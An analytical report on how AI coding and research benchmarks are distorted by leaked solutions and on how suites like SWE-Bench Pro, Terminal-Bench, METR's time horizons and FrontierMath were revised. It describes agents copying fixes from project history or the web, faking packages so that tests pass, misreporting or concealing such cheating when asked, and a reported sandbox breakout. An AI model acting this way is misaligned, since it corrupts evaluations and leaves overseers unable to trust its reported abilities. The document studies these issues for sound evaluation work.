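In 2026, evaluators found much higher rates on SWE-Bench Pro. Its containers held each project's full history, including the fix the agent was supposed to write. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the data company Datacurve reviewed a set of runs and found that about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's came from copying that fix. Most other models did not copy it. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the result, but others soon found the same problem.

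In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because of such copying. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at 73. That change doesn't measure the effect of copying, because the two tests differ in other ways. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* (2026) describes DeepSWE as 113 problems written by people, with prompts that are shorter than SWE-Bench Pro's and solutions that are about 5.5 times as long. The problems don't come from bugs that someone has already fixed, so there is no published fix for agents to find.

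The most widely quoted estimate comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how a model reviewed the logs of Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on all 731 public tasks, without being told which runs had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project history in 9%.

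Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the history removed and network access limited to sites that distribute software packages:

| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model had the largest drop in the study, so the company didn't choose its results to make itself look good.

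Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix for about 400 (63%) of the roughly 637 tasks it passed, but its score fell by only about 103 tasks in the restricted setup. It could apparently have solved around three quarters of the copied tasks without help. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports similar numbers for a frontier model that copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for about 16 points on 731 tasks, close to the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost.

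*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also summarizes another repair of the benchmark, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 new passes roughly indicate how many results change by chance, so chance probably explains little of the loss.

Opus 4.6 may have copied fixes it could have written itself. That would also explain why Datacurve found so much copying by the model while Cursor found almost no effect on its score. Or the model may have copied less in Cursor's harness. Jain notes that the amount of copying depends on the prompt and increased when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

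### When the newer model copies more

Copying matters most for comparing versions if the new version does more of it than the old one. Jain also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Standard setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
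| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard setup but by only 6.0 in the restricted setup. About nine points of the apparent progress therefore depended on access to the fixes or to other material on the web. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.6, and since the results have no error bars, a gap that small could be noise.

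Backfilling doesn't solve this problem. Cursor ran the old and new models on the same tasks in the same setup, but the comparison was still misleading because the newer model made more use of the answers it could reach.

Rankings can change too. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor tested, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last in the restricted setup. Superconductor, a company that ranks coding agents, reports that Grok 4.5 in Cursor's harness dropped from first to eighth once it could no longer access the solutions.

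### Answers found through web search

The same thing happens with questions if the model can search the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that write researched answers on six sets of medical questions. They looked for cases in which the agent had opened a page containing both the question and its answer. For Tongyi Deep Research, an open model whose searches they could follow in full, the share of questions with such a leak varied widely:

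| Benchmark | Questions tested | Answer found online |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions where its searches returned no site likely to host the benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the two scores cover different sets of questions. The agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most to its score.

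The effect is probably larger on MedMCQA. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right, and it scored 72% on the whole set without web search. If it would also have scored 72% on the leaked questions without searching, finding the answers added about five points to its overall score, roughly a third of its total gain from searching. The true effect could be smaller, since research that didn't turn up the answers would also have helped with some of those questions.

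A strong model's score may rise only slightly even when it finds many answers. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

### Why an unchanged benchmark gets easier to look up

The files of a pinned benchmark stay the same while copies and solutions accumulate on the web. Wang and colleagues found more leaks on older benchmarks, which exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to reproduce. Age isn't the only factor, since MedQA is older than MedMCQA but leaked much less.

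An agent working on an old bug can also learn from its environment that a fix exists. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The container had a newer copy of jq in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Newer models are often better at searching, and training can teach them to look for solutions. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model at the AI company Poolside whose score jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training, but not on other benchmarks. The model had learned to use the project history left in the containers. In an early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), agents copied exposed solutions in 12% of all attempts on one set of tasks, but in 43% of the attempts that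 earned a reward. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so it would have made copying more common if the developers had not removed the leaks.

But more capable models don't always copy more. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for attempts to break the rules of its hacking tests, such as searching for solutions. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested made such attempts, with no clear trend by capability. The institute thinks the details of a model's training matter more. In Cursor's tests, GPT-5.5's score fell slightly less than GPT-5.4's in the restricted setup. When the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* team left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of its runs, far below the rate at which its predecessor, Opus 4.8, looked up fixes in Cursor's tests. The tasks and prompts differed, but this is some evidence that developers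 can train models to copy less.

### Closing the network and the project history

The most direct remedy is to remove the later history from the container and cut off the internet. Epoch AI does both on SWE-bench Verified. Removing only the history isn't enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit in which agents in 24 of 66 runs downloaded the repository or the fix from the web after the developers had removed the history.

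Partial blocks can leave agents a way to find the fixes. The Center for AI Safety hides the repository history and blocks GitHub's main addresses on SWE-Bench Pro, but it warns that these measures may be incomplete. Cursor's restricted setup may also have had a gap, because it still let agents install packages. CAISI had seen o3 install the latest version of a library and read the fix in its code. Opus 4.8's score of 73.0% may therefore still include some copied fixes.

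Blocking all web access makes an evaluation somewhat less realistic. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that turned off web access even though some bug reports contain links or images that the agent might need. Its developers considered the risk of leaks more serious. The right choice depends on the task. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites, since they had often used the web for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

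Blocking the network can also cause new problems. The *SWE-Bench Pro V2* team allowed agents to contact only the server that hosts the model. Some agents that could no longer download a software package created a fake one, and their solutions passed the tests. The team now copies each agent's code changes into a fresh container before testing them, which leaves behind any fake packages stored elsewhere.

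Isolation can fail too: Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models under test broke out of their sandbox.

Evaluators need to publish whichever rule they choose. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and noticed the difference only when it read their logs.

### A fixed collection of pages

A test of web research can't simply cut off the web, but evaluators can have agents search a fixed collection of documents instead. BrowseComp-Plus does this for BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches. Every agent searches the same pages, and evaluators can give later models the same collection, so new solutions on the web no longer affect the comparison.

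Building a fixed collection takes a lot of work because it has to contain the evidence for every question and enough irrelevant material to make searching difficult, but no copies of the test. It also doesn't test how agents cope with the outdated pages, broken sites and changing search results they meet on the live web. A fixed collection seems well suited to comparing models, while a live test gives a better idea of how an agent will perform for a user.

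Carefully selected sources can still contain benchmark answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, a research agent that seems to rely on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. Valyu found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

### Reviewing logs before a score counts

Log review can reveal unexpected leaks without restricting the agent's tools, but it takes a lot of labor. In one case study, AISI analyzed 6,390 logs, many of which would fill dozens of printed pages. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 500 hours. AISI still reviews logs by hand for its published capability evaluations and acknowledges that this delays results.

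Models can do most of the log reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models check each log against a list of known shortcuts and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case only if their average rating is at least 5, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported. The reviewing models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Sharing solutions with other evaluators for this purpose creates another way for the answers to leak, so CAISI suggests giving them out only on request.

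Automated review still misses cases. On Medbullets, Wang and colleagues' detector had no false positives but found only 83% of the leaks that people had identified. AISI also treats its monitor's counts as lower bounds. Asking models what they did can't replace this review, because they often didn't report it or described it as allowed, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

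Evaluators also have to decide what to do with a flagged run. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* counts a successful run as a failure if the log shows that the agent inspected the project history in certain ways. This discourages copying, but it can penalize an agent that found nothing useful there. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes to some projects without seeing the fix it needed.

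Counting every flagged run as a failure can also make a model look much weaker than it is. If Cursor had done this for all the runs in which Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix, the model's score would have dropped from 87% to about 32%, although it scored 73% in the restricted setup. It is better to use the logs to find and close the leak, then rerun the affected tasks.

Publishing the logs lets other people do these checks later. The SWE-bench team stores the logs of leaderboard submissions, so when users discovered that agents could see later project history, they could check how much it had affected existing scores.

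## How revisions changed the scores of Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizons

Maintainers who find a leak or a faulty test usually repair the benchmark and publish new scores under the same name. Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizons were both revised this way in 2026, and their maintainers released enough detail to estimate how much of each change in score came from the revision rather than the models.

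### Nine tasks that drifted despite pinned containers

Terminal-Bench started in May 2025 with 80 command-line tasks. Version 2.0, a harder set of 89 tasks, followed that November. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* mentions that reviewers removed tasks nobody could reproduce, such as one involving a download from YouTube. The team also built the container images in advance and pinned them so every run would start from the same files.

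The tasks changed anyway. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The faults fell into three groups:

- Nine tasks depended on something outside the container that had changed since the team built the benchmark. The agents had internet access, and a pinned image can't fix the contents of a website or a package server.
- Eight tasks had limits on time or computing resources that were too tight for at least one valid solution to finish consistently.
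- Some tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. One asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different system.

Only the first group is strictly drift, since the other faults were there from the start. Many of the fixes began as user reports. The AI company Z.ai had already made its own corrected copy, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, which contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes.

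Most combinations of agent and model scored higher on the repaired version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to passing about 11 more of the 89 tasks. If its results on the 61 untouched tasks stayed the same, its success rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose by about 38 points.

After the revision, agents passed several tasks that none had ever solved, and version 2.1 has no unsolved tasks left. The unsolved tasks in version 2.0 therefore partly reflected defects in the benchmark, not only the limits of what agents could do.

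The defects also distorted estimates of how efficiently agents use tokens. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28.8% of the tokens that agents used in failed attempts at the 28 faulty tasks had gone into work verified as solvable in version 2.1. After the repairs, some agents looked more efficient and others less.

### What a stable ranking does and does not rescue

Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents in the audit hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order.

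The formula for this correlation uses the sum of the squared changes in rank. For 19 agents without ties, a correlation of 0.958 means that this sum is about 48, the same as if every agent had moved by 1.6 places. An agent near the top of the old ranking was therefore very probably still near the top of the new one. A buyer who had used version 2.0 to choose between a strong agent and a mediocre one would have had little reason to reconsider, but a buyer choosing between two agents with adjacent ranks might well have had reason to.

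Repairs can change the gap between two agents even when the ranking stays the same. If one agent gains 12 points from the repairs and another gains none, the gap changes by 12 points. Scores from the two versions still aren't comparable, since as much as 12 points of an apparent gain could come from the repairs.

The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. About two thirds of the tasks are identical in both versions, which would keep the two rankings similar even if the agents' order on the 28 repaired tasks had changed a lot. Comparing the agents on the repaired tasks alone would be a stricter test. Also, if the 19 agents range from weak to strong, the correlation among the five best, which are of most interest, could be much lower.

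### A new set of tasks under the old name

Version 3.0, from July 2026, replaced the tasks instead of repairing them. Its 74 tasks cover seven domains, and some require outputs such as chip designs, formal proofs or music scores. The best agents had crowded together near the top of version 2.1, so the team wanted harder tasks that would separate them again. Terminal-Bench published scores for six models on both versions:

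| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Every model lost at least 50 points without any change in its abilities. Grok 4.5 also fell from second place to fourth, but it had led Opus 4.8 by only 0.4 points on the old version, which is well within noise.

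The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on version 3.0. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because two models that solve nearly every task can't have very different scores. Comparing the odds of success (passes divided by failures) adjusts for this. Fable 5's odds were 1.4 times those of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 and 1.9 times on version 3.0. The new tasks seem to separate these two models better, though with only 74 tasks, chance could have affected the result.

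The team also changed the verifier to run its tests in a second container, which receives the agent's output. The system stores a copy of that output so the maintainers can regrade old runs after they correct a test. Agents still have open internet access, but Terminal-Bench tells them not to search for solutions to the specific task, an instruction it calls "surprisingly effective".

### From 74 tasks to 66

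Version 4.0 followed in August 2026 and contained no new tasks. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for four reasons:

| Reason for removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All of the latest models solved it in five out of five attempts | 2 |
| Models refused to do it | 2 |
| A solution was public | 2 |
| Unresolved problems with quality or platform compatibility | 2 |

The team also repaired 19 tasks (20 by Snorkel AI's count), adjusted memory and processor limits using Anthropic's method, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. It called the new version 4.0 instead of 3.1 because agents had to run the tasks again after these changes.

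Each reason for removing tasks affects scores differently. Removing tasks that every model solves lowers every score. A model that solved 14.3% of the 74 tasks loses 2.4 points when the maintainers remove two tasks it always passes. Removing tasks that some models refuse presumably raises those models' scores. These choices are all reasonable, and they don't matter much as long as everyone uses the same version. But a chart of the top score across many versions would understate progress if the maintainers kept removing tasks that models had learned to solve.

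Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* has the scores on the new version. For the models that also appear in the launch results for 3.0, the changes are:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.8% | 12.4% | −5.4 |
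| Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were practically tied on version 3.0. Version 4.0, a maintenance release that added no new tasks, turned that tie into a 7.2-point lead for Fable 5. Snorkel AI gives a margin of ±3.8 points for each model, so if these are 95% intervals, the lead is larger than variation between runs would explain.

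The removals alone can't account for this. Even if Fable 5 had failed all eight removed tasks, dropping them would have raised its score only to 37.9%, so at least 6.6 points must come from the repairs, the new limits, noise or a different effort setting. Opus 5 also gained about 11 points between the two versions. Longer time limits may have helped these two models more than the others, but nobody has published an experiment that changes one condition at a time.

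Grok 4.5's drop is even harder to interpret, because it ran in Cursor's harness on version 3.0 and in Grok Build on 4.0. Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit, and Terminal-Bench notes that a higher output limit might have helped. It used 21.6 billion tokens on version 4.0, more than three times as many as Opus 5.

Version 4.0 is still the latest release in Snorkel AI's list, but older versions remain in use. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% on 4.0, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the same model at 87.4%. Both scores are for OpenAI's Codex harness, so "GPT-6 Astra's score on Terminal-Bench" could mean either number.

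### A scale that should survive a change of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports its results as time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

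The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time that a quality check took. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

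Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the formula gives a 70% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 30% on an eight-hour task.

This is nearly the formula that exam designers use to link two versions of a test, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. But exam designers estimate an item's difficulty from test takers' results, whereas METR gets it from the human times. If human time measured difficulty for AI perfectly, METR could replace every task and each model's horizon would stay the same within noise.

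### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR changed a large part of the suite, which grew from 170 tasks to 228, as *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat. That left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite. METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, its own software, to AISI's Inspect.

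The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates.

For models with published estimates on both versions, the horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
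| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The order of the models barely changed, as on Terminal-Bench, but the ratios between their time horizons changed substantially. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's under the old version and 1.5 times under the new one. The ratio of o3's horizon to that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 11 to 34.

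METR offers as reassurance that most of the new estimates lie within the old 95% intervals. The exception in this table is the later GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. However, the old intervals are wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5), and they allow for a completely new draw of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should agree much more closely than those intervals require.

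The additional tasks made the estimates more precise. For Opus 4.5, they reduced the upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Separating the infrastructure from the tasks

METR ran three models on both suites with both sets of software, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. The horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
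|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

o3's time horizon rose from 94 to 119 minutes, and how much of that change is attributed to the new tasks or the new software depends on which is changed first. If the software changes first, the horizon falls by 17% and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. If the tasks change first, they raise it by 23% and the new software then adds 3%. The tasks account for most or all of the increase either way, but their estimated effect differs by a factor of more than two.

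Neither change had much effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. GPT-4o's seems to fall by about 35% with whichever change is made first, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

METR also compared success rates task by task for five models on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, perhaps because Vivaria's harness and prompts suited them. The other three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no significant difference, even though Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about a third longer in Inspect (164 minutes) than in Vivaria (122 minutes).

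METR concludes that most of the revisions came from the tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share from the infrastructure. The evidence mostly supports this, but neither comparison included GPT-5, so nobody can work out how much of its 55% increase came from each cause.

### A doubling time that fell from 165 to 131 days

The revision lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones, which makes the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the longest horizon fell from 165 to 131 days.

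METR describes this as progress being 20% more rapid, which slightly understates the change. The estimated doubling time is 21% shorter (130.8 days instead of 165.3), which makes growth 26% faster (165.3/130.8 = 1.26). Horizons grow by a factor of 6.9 per year under the new estimate, up from 4.6 under the old one.

The difference is even larger for models since 2024. Their doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats growth of about tenfold a year as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be about three years away.

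The old trend uses 17 record-setting models and the new one uses 11, so some of the change could come from the selection of models. That doesn't seem to be the main reason, because a straight line through the seven models in the earlier table, by release date, gives doubling times of about 174 days in the old version and 138 in the new, which is also a 21% drop.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, suggests why this could matter so much for older models. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI.

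In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. Both versions of GPT-4 are in this range, and their estimates fell by 35% and 57%. Part of the steeper trend may therefore come from the range where the measure is least informative. Fithian also points out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

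A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), varied the assumptions about human times, for example by taking failed human attempts into account. This raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. Replacing tasks can still change the growth rate, because new tasks can be easier for strong models and harder for weak ones, as seems to have happened in January.

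### Why METR reran only 14 of 33 models

METR had estimates for 33 models under the old version but produced new ones for only 14. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model call tools. METR skipped others because they were far from the frontier when released and were unlikely to affect the trend.

METR ran two of the 14 models, o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4, on the new tasks just before their provider withdrew them. Those runs still used Vivaria, so even the backfilled estimates mix results from two kinds of software.

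To calculate the trend since 2019, METR combined its new estimates with the old ones for the three earliest models. The doubling time barely changed, from 196 days to 197. This is weak evidence that the revision did not affect the long-term trend, because both trend lines start with the same three estimates.

### A correction that needed no new runs

METR found an error in its curve fitting a few weeks later and corrected it on March 3, 2026. According to METR, the fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

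For a strong model, most of the data are on tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds. If the fitted curve falls too slowly, it reaches 50% at too long a task length and overstates the horizon. For a weak model, the same error understates the horizon. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the January estimates above had slightly overstated the horizons of the strongest models.

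METR had kept the results for every task, so nobody had to run an agent again. METR could apply the correction to all models at once, including those that no longer exist. This is a big advantage over changing the tasks.

The episode also revealed how much the newest estimates depended on choices like this one. After the correction, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR then tried several reasonable alternatives:

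- With every task under 15 minutes counted as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this makes the model's results better. A few failures on trivial tasks had flattened the whole curve.
- With only the private tasks, about 85% of the suite, it fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes.
- With an adjustment for noise in the human times, it fell to roughly 7 hours and 40 minutes.

METR suspects that the drop in the second result mostly reflects how much influence a handful of tasks can have, though contamination could also explain it. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at that kind of work. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization.

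METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. According to Understanding AI, METR's interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6, which accounts for the choice of tasks, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### A third suite for longer tasks

The underlying problem was a lack of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even version 1.1 of the suite nearly saturated, one month after that version's release. Its longest tasks were no more than 30 hours long, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

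A successor came out on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged that none of the designs would be useful.

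*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times are estimates. In an earlier analysis, METR found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task labeled as a week of work could plausibly take two days or a month.

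Both news reports describe the original chart as showing a doubling about every four months, which is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023. METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was seven months for the period since 2019. The figures of seven, four and 3.6 months come from different suites and probably different periods, so the decline isn't reliable evidence of steady acceleration. To find out how much growth has accelerated, METR would have to fit the same period with the same models on each suite.

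### Repairing a set of questions

Benchmarks without an environment also need corrections. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, each with one definite answer. A major update in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 12 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, were corrected and 7 were removed, leaving 43.

Such a revision can change a score substantially. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, which is 18 of the 48 private problems. If the model had failed every problem that Epoch AI later removed or corrected, but its answers to the corrected ones were in fact right, its score would rise to 73% without any change in the model.

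When a revision changes only the grader, evaluators can grade stored answers again instead of rerunning the models. Epoch AI did this after it found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem in January, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. If the wording of a problem changes, the models have to try again because their old answers were to a different question.

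## Rules for versioning benchmarks and comparing scores

If maintainers correct only a benchmark's grader, evaluators can regrade the stored answers, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Changing the task wording or time limit requires new runs. Terminal-Bench and Inspect Evals now have written rules for showing such differences in the version number.

### Two numbering schemes

With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted a three-part number. Each part corresponds to something evaluators have to do with their old results:

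- Rerun: the first part rises (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) when the maintainers change anything the agent works with, such as the tasks, instructions, data, tools or computing resources.
- Regrade: the second part rises (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) when they change only the verifier, for example to loosen a strict test, close a loophole or adjust a judging model.
- Reuse: the third part rises (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) for changes that shouldn't affect scores, such as new documentation, repairs to an unreliable reference solution, or pinning a dependency that used to move.

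Terminal-Bench's older version numbers don't follow this rule. Version 2.1 changed instructions and time limits, so under the rule it would be 3.0. A new first number also no longer implies a new set of tasks, and Terminal-Bench admits this may confuse people for a while.

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets a simpler rule for more than 200 evaluations. Each has a version of the form N-X, such as 3-A. N rises when old and new results may no longer be comparable. X rises when an interface change could break users' existing commands, for example when the setting `max_toks` becomes `max_tokens`. One change can raise both, and neither ever goes back to an earlier value, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

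| Change | Terminal-Bench | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded task | Rerun | N rises |
| Longer time limit | Rerun | N rises |
| Corrected verifier | Regrade | N rises |
| Renamed setting | Not listed | X rises |
| Pinned dependency | Reuse | Not listed |
| New documentation | Reuse | No change |

### Grading old runs again

If maintainers loosen a test that has been rejecting valid solutions, a Terminal-Bench version would go from 4.0.0 to 4.1.0, and evaluators would run the new test on the saved outputs of their old runs. On Inspect Evals, the version would go from 3-A to 4-A, which marks the old and new scores as not comparable. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* offers two remedies, and both require running a model again.

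Terminal-Bench's rule can save a lot of money here. Inspect Evals' rule is more cautious and probably easier to apply across 200 evaluations from many contributors, but readers who see a new N have to check the changelog to find out whether regrading would have been enough.

Regrading works only if the evaluator kept what the verifier checks. For a question, that is the model's reply. For a software task, it is usually the agent's code changes and the original container image. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, from July 2026, describes a task template with a step that saves those code changes in the record of the run. This is enough if the tests check only the code. If the task was to set up a server or fill in a database, the evaluator needs a copy of the final state. If the evaluator kept only the verdict, the old model has to run again.

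Regrading old runs after closing a loophole can understate a model's score, although Terminal-Bench lists this change under "regrade". Suppose an old model passed 50 of 100 tasks, ten of them by overwriting the test files. The corrected verifier rejects those ten, so the regraded score is 40%. Without the loophole, the model might have solved six of the ten properly and scored 46%. A new model that also scores 46% would appear to have gained six points. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting every copied fix as a failure would have understated Opus 4.8's score by about 40 points. Runs that used a loophole should therefore be repeated, while the others can be regraded.

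In other cases the rule is stricter than it needs to be. Terminal-Bench treats the removal of tasks as a reason to rerun, but an evaluator who has the old results for each task can leave out the removed ones and recalculate the average. If a release changes only the wording of three tasks, just those three need new runs, as long as the old model and harness are still available. Version 4.0 set a new time limit for every task, so every task needed a new run. Terminal-Bench has a changelog for each task, so evaluators can check which ones a release affects.

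### Is it always safe to pin a dependency?

Terminal-Bench puts "pinning moving dependencies" under "reuse". Pinning makes future runs more reproducible, but the old runs may not match them.

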